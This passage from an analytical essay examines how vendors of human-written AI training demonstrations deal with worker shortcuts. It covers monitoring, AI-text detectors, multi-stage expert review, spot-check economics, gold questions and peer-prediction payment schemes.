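| Zaidan and Callison-Burch | Neither | Translations | Guarded against pasting |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Neither; the later study varied instructions and obstacles | Summaries | A third or more used a model; prevention halved it |
| The retail expert | The vendor cut her time, with no comparison group | Prompts | She used chatbots after the cuts |

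The experiments that varied time didn't look for shortcuts in writing. Other studies found shortcuts but didn't vary time or pay. Most people in those studies were paid piece rates, so they were under pressure to hurry whether they took shortcuts or typed every word themselves. Huynh, Bigham and Eskenazi (2021), in *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs*, say that low pay makes workers spend less time on a task and usually lowers the quality of the data. Their own study recorded what Mechanical Turk jobs paid and how clear the instructions were, but didn't examine the answers.

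The later study by Veselovsky and colleagues offers the closest evidence on whether time limits encourage shortcuts. They disabled copy and paste, which made using a language model slower, and fewer workers used one. This is strong evidence that workers respond to how much time a shortcut saves. A tighter time limit makes the saved time matter more, so it should lead more workers to take shortcuts, though this is an inference from the copy-and-paste result.

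A vendor could test it directly. Cutting the paid time from 50 minutes to 30 changes two things at once, since the writer has less time and also earns less for each answer. To separate them, the vendor could randomly assign writers to four groups:

| | 30 minutes allowed | 50 minutes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| $20 for each answer | A | B |
| $33.33 for each answer | C | D |

The $33.33 is 50 minutes' pay at $40 an hour. If writers in C take more shortcuts than those in D, the lack of time is the cause, and if those in B take more than those in D, the cause is the lower pay. Graders would have to count pasted answers separately from wrong ones. Most vendors already change time limits mid-project, so they would only need to change them for half of the writers first.

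### Watching the screen

Some vendors monitor workers to catch those who take shortcuts. Mercor's contractors run a program called Insightful, which according to Dzieza tracks their time to the second and records everything they do on the computer. Mercor can deduct time that the program classifies as unproductive, and after a few minutes without typing, the program displays a prompt to check whether the contractor is still working.

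A writer who pastes in a chatbot's answer while the program is running runs a real risk of being caught. But Chris and the retail expert both turned the program off, and anyone can consult a chatbot on a phone. Because the program also determines the writer's pay, people who want to work unpaid to meet a target have as much reason to turn it off as people who want to cheat. The vendor therefore can't tell from a gap in the record whether a writer was cheating or working unpaid.

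Monitoring creates its own risks. According to Bianet, several class actions in April 2026 followed a security breach that exposed recorded job interviews, facial data and screenshots of Mercor workers' computers. Screenshots taken while someone writes demonstrations may also contain the developer's confidential prompts.

A keystroke record limited to the answer box, like the one Veselovsky and colleagues used, collects much less. It can show that a 600-word answer appeared all at once, and a vendor could then ask the writer about it. It can't catch someone who reads a chatbot's answer on another screen and types it out, though retyping saves less time than pasting.

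### Detectors and false accusations

Vendors such as Scale also use software to detect chatbot text, but early detectors were poor. OpenAI withdrew its own in July 2023 because it was too inaccurate. By the company's figures, it detected only 26 per cent of machine-written text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human writing.

Detectors of machine-written text make more mistakes with people writing in a second language. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT Detectors Are Biased against Non-Native English Writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English proficiency test. On average, the detectors classed 61 per cent of the essays as machine-written, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. The detectors made few mistakes with essays by American eighth-graders. They were more likely to flag predictable wording, and people writing in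 a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the wording of the test essays, the share flagged fell to about 12 per cent, so a writer could have used ChatGPT to avoid being flagged.

Detectors have improved since. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared several and found that the best, a commercial product called Pangram, almost never mistook human text for AI text, or the reverse, on medium and long passages. Some people are also good at spotting AI text. In *People Who Frequently Use ChatGPT for Writing Tasks Are Accurate and Robust Detectors of AI-Generated Text* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), five such people judged 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. Neither study covered demonstrations, which pose an unusual difficulty because vendors ask people to write in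 the voice of a helpful chatbot, and an honest writer who does this well will sound like one.

Even a good detector wrongly flags some honest answers, and a vendor should trust a single flag less when few of its writers paste answers. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of pasted answers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. If 300 of 1,000 answers are pasted, it flags 270 of them and 14 honest ones, so about 5 per cent of its flags are wrong. If only 50 are pasted, it flags 45 of them and 19 honest ones, so about 30 per cent of its flags are wrong.

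At that rate, an honest writer who submits 200 answers would expect about four false flags. If the mistakes were independent, the writer would have only a 2 per cent chance of getting none. In practice they would cluster on people whose natural style resembles a model's, so some writers would get dozens of flags and others none. A vendor that closes accounts after one flag would lose many of its most productive honest writers, and one that looks for repeated flags would still lose those who happen to write like a model.

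A vendor can reduce these mistakes by comparing suspect answers with text written for the same kind of task, as Veselovsky and colleagues did. It can have the common chatbots answer its own prompts and look for writers whose answers match them unusually closely, and it can compare a suspect answer with what the same person wrote during a supervised trial. It can also ask writers for evidence of their work. WebGPT's contractors collected quotations before they wrote, and a writer who has to mark the clauses used in an answer about a lease has to consult the lease. A chatbot could pick out the clauses instead, but someone would have to give it the lease, which the hurried writer did not do.

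## What successive expert reviews catch and miss

A reviewer can find some defects, like those in the hurried answer about the lease, only by reading the source. Review procedures differ in whether they get anyone to read it and in who repairs the defects.

### Three designs

Find-Fix-Verify, the procedure Bernstein and colleagues built into their word processor, divides editing among three groups of strangers. Several workers mark the parts of a paragraph that need attention, and the software keeps the parts that at least a fifth of them marked. A few other workers each propose a correction for one of those parts. A third group then votes on the corrections, and nobody may vote on their own. Bernstein and colleagues separated finding from fixing because a lazy worker who does both will fix the easiest mistake and stop.

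In test passages with 49 errors, the proofreading version found 33 (67 per cent) and corrected 29 of them. Microsoft Word's grammar checker found 15, but the two together found 40 because they tended to catch different mistakes.

Argonaut, a system that Haas and colleagues described in 2015, keeps each task whole. More trusted workers review the tasks that seem to need it most, and some tasks get a second review. Choosing those tasks well matters when money is short. Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers are defective, a reviewer catches 60 per cent of the defects in the answers they read, and the vendor can afford 1,000 reviews. One review of every answer leaves 120 defective, and two reviews of a random half leave 174. But if the vendor can identify a riskier half that contains 240 of the defects, two reviews of that half leave about 98.

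A third arrangement returns the work to the writer with comments. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes an OpenAI project that trained a model to summarise novels by summarising short passages, then summarising the summaries. People wrote demonstrations for both steps. A second person often gave detailed feedback on a finished task, and the writer could respond. The writer who overlooked clause 14 finds out about it this way, and a writer can correct a reviewer who has misread the lease. The project paid by the hour, so writers lost no pay by replying.

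Wu and colleagues also timed the work, which gives an idea of how long a proper review takes. For a short passage, people took about 2.5 minutes to read it and 4 minutes to write a summary. A reviewer who reads the passage therefore spends 38 per cent of the writer's total time before making any comments. For a whole book, reading took over 12 hours and writing the summary a little over one, so checking a summary against the book would take nearly as long as producing it.

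The project avoided that by having people judge each higher-level summary only against the lower-level summaries it came from. They therefore couldn't notice if a lower-level summary had confused two characters. Wu and colleagues write that letting people consult the original text might have reduced this build-up of errors. A vendor also saves effort, and takes the same risk, when its reviewers check an answer about a lease against a rubric instead of the lease.

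### How much another stage adds

If a share p of the answers is defective and each of k stages independently catches a share d of the defects that reach it, the share left is

p × (1 − d)ᵏ

If 30 per cent of the answers are defective before review and each stage catches 60 per cent of the defects that reach it, 12 per cent of the answers are still defective after one stage and 4.8 per cent after two. This assumes that a defect the first reviewer missed is no harder for the second reviewer to find than any other. If every reviewer misses the same defects, 12 per cent of the answers remain defective however many stages the vendor adds.

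Real projects probably fall between these extremes. Suppose 200 of the 300 defects are visible to anyone who reads the answer, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of those. The other 100 are shortcuts that read well, and reviewers catch none of them. The first stage still catches 180 of the 300 defects, or 60 per cent, the same as in the other two cases.

| Stages | Defective answers per 1,000 if misses are independent | If 100 defects are invisible to reviewers | If all reviewers miss the same defects |
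|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 48 | 102 | 120 |
| 3 | 19 | 100 | 120 |

At $10 a review, the first stage costs about $56 for each defect it catches. A second stage costs $139 per defect caught if the two stages miss defects independently, but $556 if there are 100 defects that reviewers can't see. The vendor could use that money to pay writers for a good deal more reading time.

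A vendor can't tell which case it is in from how closely its reviewers agree. With 100 invisible defects, two reviewers working separately would each find 180 of the other defects and have 162 in common, which looks like thorough work, but the 100 would never show up in the comparison. To estimate the number of invisible defects, the vendor needs to either plant defects of its own or have someone redo the task from the source.

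### Feedback from experts, tested against feedback from other workers

Most descriptions of review have no comparison group. In *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised trial in which Mechanical Turk workers read a passage and wrote multiple-choice questions about it, each with four answers. One group only wrote questions. A second also explained the reasoning behind each question. The other two groups completed a tutorial and three small practice rounds, with feedback after each round, and only the better workers continued. In one of these groups, experts gave all the feedback. In the other, experts assessed the tutorial and the first practice round, and the best workers took over after that.

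The aim was to collect questions that people could answer and models couldn't. The table shows how many percentage points higher people scored than two models, RoBERTa and UnifiedQA, on the questions where everyone who checked the answer agreed.

| Group | Lead over RoBERTa | Lead over UnifiedQA | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | 7.0 | 2.9 | $1.75 |
| Writing and explaining | 5.5 | 2.9 | $2.00 |
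| Feedback mainly from other workers | 9.7 | 1.4 | $5.00 |
| Feedback from experts | 13.9 | 6.7 | $3.76 |

Including the experts' own time raises the last figure to $4.23, which is still less than the cost of feedback from workers. Worker feedback was expensive because five people assessed every question. The workers' assessments were also much less consistent, scoring 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, compared with 0.65 for the experts. In the group that workers mostly assessed, the questions became harder mainly between the first and second practice rounds, right after the only round that experts assessed.

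The trial doesn't show whether experts improved the writers or just picked out the good ones, because only a fifth of the people who finished the tutorial reached the final round. The comparison between the last two groups is less affected by this problem, since both had a tutorial, feedback and selection. It suggests that a vendor shouldn't expect much from reviewers who know no more than the writers.

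The study is also limited as evidence about demonstrations because Nangia and colleagues measured how difficult the questions were, while a buyer of demonstrations mostly wants correct and complete answers. Training a model on the expert group's questions gave no clear advantage over training on the other groups' questions, but the datasets had about 1,500 questions each and may have been too small to show one.

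Asking workers for explanations failed because they had no explicit incentive to write good ones, and many took shortcuts. In a sample of 100 explanations, about 48 were copies or near-copies of others, and nearly all of those were empty, such as "Good and deep knowledge is needed to answer this question". Reviewers need something specific to check. If a demonstration is about a lease, for example, a reviewer can check a marked clause against it in seconds, but can learn little from a general assurance that the writer read it.

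Expert review let through stock questions that would fit any passage, such as "Which of the following is true?" In a sample of 200 questions from each group, these made up 15 per cent of the expert group's questions, compared with 3 per cent in the group that only wrote. The experts graded questions partly for creativity, but they looked at as few as four from each worker in a round. Among so few, a stock question can look reasonable, and its answer choices may still make it difficult.

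To catch writers' habits, someone has to look across the whole dataset. Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, using the inference task in which workers write sentences that are true, possibly true or false given a text. Linguists examined the data after each of five week-long rounds. From the second round on, they banned words that gave away the type of sentence, adding five to seven each round, and offered small bonuses for other techniques, such as drawing on background knowledge. A control group worked without the linguists.

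Models scored about five percentage points lower on the resulting sentences, and the sentences' type was harder to guess without seeing the text. But models trained on them did no better on other datasets, so as far as anyone could measure, the linguists had fixed only the faults they looked for. Including the linguists' time, each example cost 31 per cent more than the control group's 38 cents.

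A third group could also talk to the linguists on Slack. This raised the extra cost to 58 per cent and had no measurable effect on the data. The result counts against the conditions view, in which contact between writers and researchers is valuable. But this is only one study, and only 16 workers were still active in the chat by the fourth round. It also dealt with short sentences, and a writer with a four-page lease and ambiguous instructions has more to ask about.

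### Recent pipelines

*VeriWeb* (2025) comes closest to the demonstrations that developers now buy. It contains 302 research tasks on the web, each with a recording of a person carrying it out, on average over 272 steps such as clicks and keystrokes. Models helped to write and screen the tasks, and people reviewed the demonstrations in a four-stage process:

1. One of 30 annotators performs the task without AI tools, records the screen and fills in the answers. This takes one to two hours and pays $50.
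2. Two teams of two reviewers check the search steps, the evidence and the answers. Neither team sees the other's comments.
3. The annotator revises the work, and it goes back again if it still falls short.
4. A reviewer who took no part in the earlier stages accepts or rejects it.

The second and fourth stages are meant to make reviewers' misses independent, because a reviewer who can see a colleague's comments tends to look where the colleague looked. The recordings also help because they let reviewers see skipped steps that a finished answer would hide. Most items satisfied reviewers after at most two rounds of revision, but that figure doesn't measure how much the reviewers overlooked.

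*FINCH* (2025) is a set of 172 finance and accounting assignments, drawn largely from the spreadsheets and emails of the energy company Enron, with a reference solution for each. Two colleagues typically reviewed each assignment, one of them a full-time reviewer who wrote no assignments. Models served as secondary checkers, and a person had to verify any problems they flagged. About 40 per cent of the assignments needed at least one revision, and more than 20 assignments went through three or more rounds. The work took over 700 hours, or about four hours per assignment.

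Reviewers in *FINCH* returned 40 per cent of first drafts for revision, but that rate is hard to interpret on its own. If they returned every defective draft and no sound ones, 40 per cent of the drafts were defective. If they returned no sound drafts but caught only 60 per cent of the defective ones, two thirds of all drafts were defective and over a quarter passed that review with defects. A high revision rate advertised by a vendor could therefore reflect careful reviewing or poor first drafts.

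*VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports how much work reviewers returned and what they missed. Models used public documents to write questions in fields such as finance and law, each with a reference answer and scoring rules. Models also did every review during production, while ordinary code checked quotations and arithmetic. At first review, one model saw only what a person answering the question would see, and it returned 22 per cent of the finance tasks and 7 per cent of the law tasks. Another compared the question, the reference answer and the scoring rules, and it returned 47 and 38 per cent respectively.

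People then checked a sample of the finished work. Two reviewers with finance backgrounds examined 186 finance tasks and found a substantive problem in 12 (6.5 per cent). In nine of the 12, the scoring rules included a requirement that wasn't in the question. Only one had a misstatement or omission in the reference answer, the part most like a demonstration. A legal expert found a problem in one of 50 law tasks.

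These counts are probably minimums. One finance reviewer flagged 14 tasks and the other flagged five, with only four in common. The second reviewer therefore missed at least seven of the 12 confirmed problems, despite looking for such problems and having the sources available.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues had the same model write 50 finance tasks from the same sources in a single session, without any review. Sixteen had a defective reference answer, compared with four of 50 from the full system. The full system also settles the answer before writing the question, so the difference can't be attributed to the reviews alone.

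### Reading an answer and working it out again

The most useful experiment in *VADE* changes what a reviewer sees. In the normal process, a second model receives the evidence and a description of what to work out, but not the reference answer. It produces its own answer, and a third model compares that with the reference answer. Chen and colleagues took 133 defects that this comparison had exposed and gave the unrepaired versions to an inspector, a model that looked for mistakes using both the evidence and the reference answer. A second inspector read the first one's report and checked again.

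Between them, the two inspectors found 57 per cent of the defects and partly identified another 11 per cent. They missed 42 defects (32 per cent) entirely, and repairing 29 of those had required changing the main conclusion. The inspectors mostly caught wrong numbers and missing evidence. They did badly when an answer was internally consistent but the same evidence also supported a different answer, missing 16 of 28 such defects. They also missed 7 of the 12 conclusions that went further than the evidence.

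The test favours the comparison method because it includes only defects that method had already found, and inspectors may catch others. The reviewers were also models, and people might behave differently, though the mechanism is plausible for them too. Someone who reads "the lease sets no limit on the amount" and then turns to clause 9 to check the notice period will find that it is right. A reader who starts with the lease and the question is more likely to reach clause 14 before knowing what answer to expect.

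A vendor could therefore give its second reviewer the prompt and the lease, ask for a short answer with clause numbers, and only then show the writer's version. This costs more than having the reviewer read a finished answer, perhaps nearly as much as having one written, so it makes most sense for prompts where a hidden omission is likely. Models may be able to do some of this work cheaply. On 50 of the finance tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra each found all five problems the human experts had found. But nine of the 14 tasks Fable flagged, and seven of the 12 Astra flagged, had no confirmed problem, so a person would still have to check the flags.

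### Exam questions that experts approved

Developers rarely publish the demonstrations they buy, so outsiders can't count the errors that reviewers let through, but they can do so for published exams. Academic experts wrote the 2,500 very hard questions in Humanity's Last Exam to test models. Graduate-level reviewers gave feedback on each question, and organisers and expert reviewers then approved it. According to Ríos (2025), reviewers were told to spend no more than five minutes checking each rationale, the written reasoning behind an answer. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that the exam did not require a full accuracy check.

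FutureHouse, which builds AI research tools, later audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions, using its own literature-search software and independent experts. It concluded that published research directly contradicted about 29 per cent of the official answers. Ríos reports that the research supported about half, and that the remaining fifth or so depended on interpretation. Scale AI, which had helped to produce the exam, then ran its own check and put the error rate remaining after two rounds of expert review at 18 per cent.

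Mathematics has had similar trouble, even though experts can settle an answer by proof. The research organisation Epoch AI has had to correct some faulty problems in FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult mathematics questions. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for the hardest tasks in more than 30 published tests of AI agents and rejected roughly a third of the candidates as broken. One coding task marked correct solutions as failures because they didn't use names the instructions never mentioned.

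These rates are too high to apply directly to demonstrations. Humanity's Last Exam accepted a question only if leading models got it wrong, and a question with a wrong official answer almost always passes that test. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 have wrong official answers, and models correctly answer 85 per cent of the rest. The filter keeps about 142 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, so about a quarter of the accepted questions are faulty, compared with 5 per cent of those submitted. Shi and colleagues also began with the tasks that models failed most often.

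An exam answer is also short and usually either right or wrong, whereas a demonstration about a lease can have one wrong date and still show the model how to cite a clause. The demonstration's reviewer also has the lease to check it against, while the reviewer of a chemistry question may have to search the literature.

Demonstrations can also be filtered by whether the model fails on the prompt, as on the project where Katya had to write prompts that the model would fail on. If the vendor checks for failure by comparing the model's reply with the writer's answer, writers who make mistakes will pass more often than careful ones. When the two answers disagree, the reviewer should therefore check the source rather than take the disagreement as evidence that the prompt is good.

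Nobody has had the same exam questions reviewed again with more time, so the five-minute limit may not have caused the errors. It does restrict how much a reviewer can read. Someone who reads 500 words in two minutes can read 1,250 in five, while a four-page lease may have 2,000.

### Reviewers' own pay and quotas

Like writers, reviewers who are paid per item earn more by working faster. If a vendor pays $5 per review, a reviewer who takes 15 minutes to read the lease and the answer earns $20 an hour, while one who skims the answer in three minutes earns $100. A quota of 12 reviews an hour works much like the five-minute limit, even if the reviewer is paid by the hour.

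Skimming is also harder to detect in a reviewer than in a writer. If 30 per cent of answers are defective, a first-stage reviewer who approves everything is right 70 per cent of the time. The same reviewer would be right 88 per cent of the time in a second stage that receives 12 per cent defective work, and about 95 per cent of the time in a third. Each added stage therefore gives its reviewers fewer defects to find and makes those who approve without reading look more competent. Reviewers who know that someone else will check after them, or has already checked, also have a reason to read less carefully. If they do, d falls as k rises, and the second stage adds less than the formula predicts even when misses are independent.

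Models also approve text without reading all of it. Chen and colleagues replayed the steps of one finance task with a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B. In one check, it read about 20,000 of a document's roughly 25,000 characters and reported that the text matched the source exactly. The question called for a ranking but didn't specify whether to rank by size or by percentage. In the original run, several successive steps, up to the formal review, missed this problem before the last one caught it.

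In *VeriWeb*, two pairs of reviewers share a $20 bonus for each review, and 80 per cent goes to the pair whose feedback is judged more comprehensive, actionable and insightful. If each pair splits its share evenly, each winner gets $8 and each loser $2. A pair that approves without comment will probably lose, so the scheme discourages free-riding, but it also rewards reviewers for finding something to say about work that is already good. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument applies here too, because comments are easier to count than defects that matter. The scheme depends heavily on whoever judges the feedback knowing the task well enough to disregard padding.

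Unnecessary comments do harm when they lead to unnecessary changes. In a study by Bernstein and colleagues, a worker trying to correct someone else's text mistakenly changed a novel into a film. If each review stage repaired 60 per cent of the defective answers but damaged 2 per cent of the sound ones, a set of 1,000 answers with 300 defective would have 134 defective after one stage and 71 after two. If reviewers never added mistakes, those numbers would be 120 and 48. With further stages, the number of defective answers would level off at about 32, where reviewers add errors as fast as they remove them.

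To guard against this, Find-Fix-Verify has other people vote on each correction, and *VADE* sends every repaired task through review again. A vendor can also let reviewers comment but leave the changes to the writer, who has already read the lease and can object to a bad suggestion. That is slower, and the writer must still be on the project when the comments arrive.

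## How spot-checks change the behaviour of writers

Spot-checks catch only a few bad answers. Most of their benefit comes from writers who take more care because they don't know which answers the vendor will inspect.

### When a shortcut stops paying

Suppose a vendor inspects a share r of all answers, its inspectors recognise a share d of the shortcuts they look at, and a writer they catch loses F dollars. If a shortcut saves the writer time worth s dollars, it stops paying when

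r × d × F > s

Spot-checks deter a shortcut when the penalty a writer can expect, on average, is greater than the value of the time saved. In the earlier example of a $12 answer about a lease, a careful writer took 40 minutes and a hurried one took 15, a saving of 25 minutes, worth $7.50 at $18 an hour. If the vendor inspects 10 per cent of answers and recognises 60 per cent of the shortcuts in them, it catches 6 shortcuts in every 100. The penalty therefore has to exceed $7.50 ÷ 0.06, or $125, because a writer who hurries every answer saves that much time, on average, over the roughly 17 shortcuts taken for each one caught.

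The risk of losing the $12 fee reduces the writer's expected pay by only 72 cents. Even if the vendor inspected everything, this risk wouldn't deter the writer, because inspectors recognise only 60 per cent of shortcuts and would have to reject about 63 per cent before the writer merely broke even by taking one on this answer.

| Share of answers inspected | Penalty needed if inspectors recognise 60% of shortcuts | Penalty needed if they recognise 20% |
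|---|---|---|
| 5% | $250 | $750 |
| 10% | $125 | $375 |
| 20% | $62.50 | $187.50 |
| 50% | $25 | $75 |
| 100% | $12.50 | $37.50 |

Inspectors who check demonstrations about a lease without opening the lease might recognise only 20 per cent of the faulty ones. If opening it raised that to 60 per cent, it would deter writers from careless work as much as tripling the number of inspections, because either change would triple the chance that a faulty demonstration is caught.

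Rare spot-checks could in theory deter careless work if the penalties were harsh enough, but *Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that payments in most real applications can't go below zero. A vendor can't realistically fine a writer $125 over a $12 answer, but it can stop giving them work. If the project pays $18 an hour and the writer's next best job pays $15, losing the project costs the writer $3 for every hour of work it still had to offer. A writer who expects ten hours a week for another eight weeks has $240 to lose and will work carefully, while one who expects the project to end after this week has only $30 to lose and will hurry. Vendors that end projects without warning therefore weaken their main penalty, because writers stop counting on future work.

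Higher pay strengthens the deterrent. At $23 an hour, the 25 minutes are worth about $9.60 and the necessary penalty rises to $160, but the remaining 80 hours of work are worth $640 more than the alternative. Economists call pay set above the going rate for reasons like this an efficiency wage.

Writers act on their beliefs about r, d and F, much as they act on their beliefs about acceptance. Dismissing a writer for skipping the lease deters others from skipping it only if they know the reason for the dismissal. The Surge AI workers who logged in to an empty list of tasks had no explanation to pass on to their colleagues.

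### Rational cheaters in a call centre

The formula assumes that writers are what economists call rational cheaters, people who cheat whenever they expect to gain by it. *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) tested this assumption on call-centre employees who asked people for donations. Employees earned more for successful calls, so they could gain by reporting pledges that nobody had made. The company phoned some of the supposed donors to check. The experiment varied how often the company exposed false claims while employees did their ordinary jobs.

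Many of the employees behaved like rational cheaters, but many others did not respond to changes in monitoring. How employees responded was related to how they felt the company treated them in general.

This result supports spot-checks, but also limits what a vendor can expect from them. If 40 of 100 writers weigh the risk of being caught and the other 60 would read the lease anyway, more inspections can deter only the 40, while all 100 put up with the intrusion and the occasional false accusation. Treating the 60 badly might lead some of them to start weighing that risk too. The link between cheating and feelings about the company doesn't prove this, since people who cheat may also find reasons to resent their employer.

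Checking was also easier in the call centre than it is with demonstrations, since a donor can usually say whether they made a pledge.

### Gold questions

Vendors can make inspection cheaper by mixing in gold questions, tasks whose answers they already know. If the task is to choose the better of two replies, software can compare the worker's choice with the known answer at almost no cost. According to *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, a gold question should have a highly certain answer and look like the ordinary tasks. If careful people disagree about the answer, a wrong choice is weak evidence of low effort, and if the question stands out, workers can take care with it and hurry through the rest.

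The same paper reports an experiment in which 90 people on Prolific compared replies. Some of the test questions contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". Others were ordinary-looking pairs with a clear answer. The researchers compared people who got every test question right with those who missed at least one, looking at their accuracy on the remaining tasks. The gap was larger when the ordinary-looking questions were used to divide people. This shows that such questions identify careful workers better, but not that they made anyone more careful.

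To find questions with clear answers, the researchers used a reward model to predict which of two replies people would prefer, and kept the pairs with the most confident predictions. On most of the six datasets they tried, the most confident tenth of predictions matched people's choices more than 90 per cent of the time. However, a worker who hands the job to a chatbot would probably also get these questions right.

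Adding gold questions doesn't always make workers more careful. Suppose a worker earns a bonus for getting at least 80 per cent of the gold questions right. With ten gold questions, someone who is right 90 per cent of the time has a 93 per cent chance of the bonus. With 100 questions, someone who is right only 85 per cent of the time has the same chance, because luck matters less. A worker who knows this can put in less effort. The paper proves more generally that, as the number of questions grows, effort falls towards the level needed to reach the pass mark. The vendor therefore has to raise the pass mark as it adds questions.

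Written demonstrations are hard to spot-check mainly because there is no single right answer for software to compare them with. The paper's model gives each written answer a quality score, but someone still has to produce that score. A vendor can partly solve this by planting a detail that a careful writer can't miss, such as an unusual cap on rent increases in a lease, and checking whether the answer mentions it. This would catch hurried writers cheaply, but it wouldn't show whether the rest of the answer was any good.

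Gold questions for writing are also expensive. The paper recommends between a few tens and a hundred questions, and warns that workers can defeat a system with too few. On a project the size of InstructGPT, where each writer would produce about 325 demonstrations, gold questions would make up roughly a tenth to a third of each writer's work. A label takes seconds, but each gold answer about a lease takes 40 minutes and costs $12. If the vendor saves money by reusing the same few leases, writers who compare notes will soon recognise them.

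### Paying workers for agreeing with each other

When nobody knows the right answers, a vendor can give the same task to several workers and pay them when their answers agree. Some versions pay more for agreement on unusual answers, or subtract the agreement expected by chance. Researchers call these methods peer prediction. They need no expert, and seem a natural way to make a small number of spot-checks more effective.

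Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that spot-checks can work less well when combined with peer prediction, which rewards workers according to how their reports compare with one another's. Their main example is students who grade one another's essays. If all the students grade by length, formatting or grammar, they can agree without reading the essays carefully. Gao and colleagues prove that no general method based only on workers' reports can guarantee that careful work earns the highest reward, because the method can't distinguish the judgment the teacher wants from a superficial one that everyone shares.

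Combining the two methods can require more expert checks, as an invented example shows. Suppose a careful judgment takes $2 worth of extra effort and earns a worker $8 more than a superficial one when an expert checks it. Under spot-checks alone, workers get a flat payment for unchecked judgments, so they gain from being careful once experts check more than 25 per cent of judgments.

Now suppose the customer replaces the flat payment with $10 for each unchecked judgment that matches another worker's. Careful workers match each other 80 per cent of the time, a careful and a superficial worker match 50 per cent of the time, and workers who go by length always match. If everyone else is careful, comparison works well even without experts, because care earns $8 minus $2 of effort and a glance earns $5. But if everyone else goes by length, a worker who starts reading the essays sees their pay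 for unchecked work fall from $10 to $5. With r as the share that experts check, care then pays only if

8r > 2 + 5 × (1 − r)

which requires checks on more than 54 per cent of judgments. Even if all the workers could switch to careful reading together, they would be better off only with checks on more than 40 per cent. Gao and colleagues prove that, under natural conditions, none of the general peer-prediction methods they know of can guarantee careful work with fewer checks than spot-checks need alone. Their own earlier peer-grading system, which used only spot-checks, worked well over three years in a large class.

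Xu and colleagues claim to "refute, or at least qualify" that conclusion. They simulated 50 workers answering 500 questions, where each question had four possible answers and went to five workers. For one level of effort, they found that rewarding simple agreement between workers could sustain it for less money than having experts check 60 per cent of the answers. But their simulated workers honestly report what they see, so they can't all agree to judge by length instead. The two papers also measure different things. Xu and colleagues calculate how much money it takes to sustain a given effort, whereas Gao and colleagues calculate how many expert checks it takes to stop workers from settling on a lazy shortcut. Both results can be right, so a vendor needs to know whether its workers will report honestly or might settle on such a shortcut.

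Experiments with real workers have had mixed results. Gao and colleagues cite several in which people reported honestly and one in which they settled together on uninformative answers. Ho and colleagues note that Shaw, Horton and Chen tested four performance-based schemes, and only the one that penalised disagreement with other workers produced results significantly different from the control group's.

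Xu and colleagues' method also pays workers according to their rank, which has its own risks. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* reports a field experiment in another call centre, covering more than 6,500 calls to donors by over 80 workers. Paying workers by their performance relative to colleagues raised productivity compared with a fixed wage, but also led to considerable cheating and sabotage of co-workers.

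Comparing two writers' answers to the same prompt has limited use for checking demonstrations, since two good answers about a lease may have hardly a sentence in common. A vendor could compare the dates, sums and clause numbers in them, but it would have to pay at least two writers to answer each prompt. Agreement can now also mislead, because two writers who paste in the same chatbot's answer will match more closely than two who read the lease and made different small mistakes.

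### Wrongful rejection

Inspectors sometimes penalise good work. If they wrongly find fault with a share f of the careful answers they inspect, taking care protects a writer less than it should, and the condition becomes

r × (d − f) × F > s

Gao and colleagues' condition for spot-checks has the same form, because it compares what careful and careless workers can expect when an expert checks them. With the earlier figures and an f of 10 per cent, the necessary penalty rises from $125 to $150. The effect on careful writers is much larger. They each have a 1 per cent chance of a wrongful finding on each answer, and a 63 per cent chance of at least one in 100 answers. If they write ten answers a week and the vendor dismisses people after one finding, it will lose most of them within a few months.

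Appeals can reduce this risk with little extra work. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 answers are hurried and the vendor inspects 100 at random. It will correctly penalise about 18 and wrongly penalise about 7. Even if writers appeal every penalty, someone has to recheck only about 25 answers. If appeals overturn 80 per cent of the wrongful findings and 10 per cent of the correct ones, f falls to 2 per cent and d to 54 per cent. The necessary penalty falls slightly, to $144, and a careful writer's chance of a wrongful finding in 100 answers falls from 63 per cent to 18 per cent. Appeals help less if the second inspector doesn't open the lease, or if writers aren't paid for the time they spend arguing their case.

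Graded penalties help further. If the vendor waits for a second upheld finding before dismissing anyone, a careful writer has less than a 2 per cent chance of dismissal over 100 answers, while someone who hurries every answer has a 97 per cent chance. The first finding then has little consequence for the writer, but the vendor can make up for this by inspecting more of that writer's work afterwards. These figures assume that an inspector's mistakes fall at random, but they may cluster on the same writers, as a detector's false flags may.

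Writers who fear inspectors can also start writing for them instead of the user. If inspectors look for clause numbers, writers will cite more clauses, relevant or not. If one inspector thinks every legal answer should recommend a lawyer, cautious writers will recommend one everywhere. Requiring inspectors to name the instruction an answer broke would make it harder for them to enforce their own tastes.

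*The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* notes that strict punishment can also reduce productivity and harm morale. That would be a serious problem for a vendor whose best writers take care without being watched.

### New accounts and closer checks on newcomers

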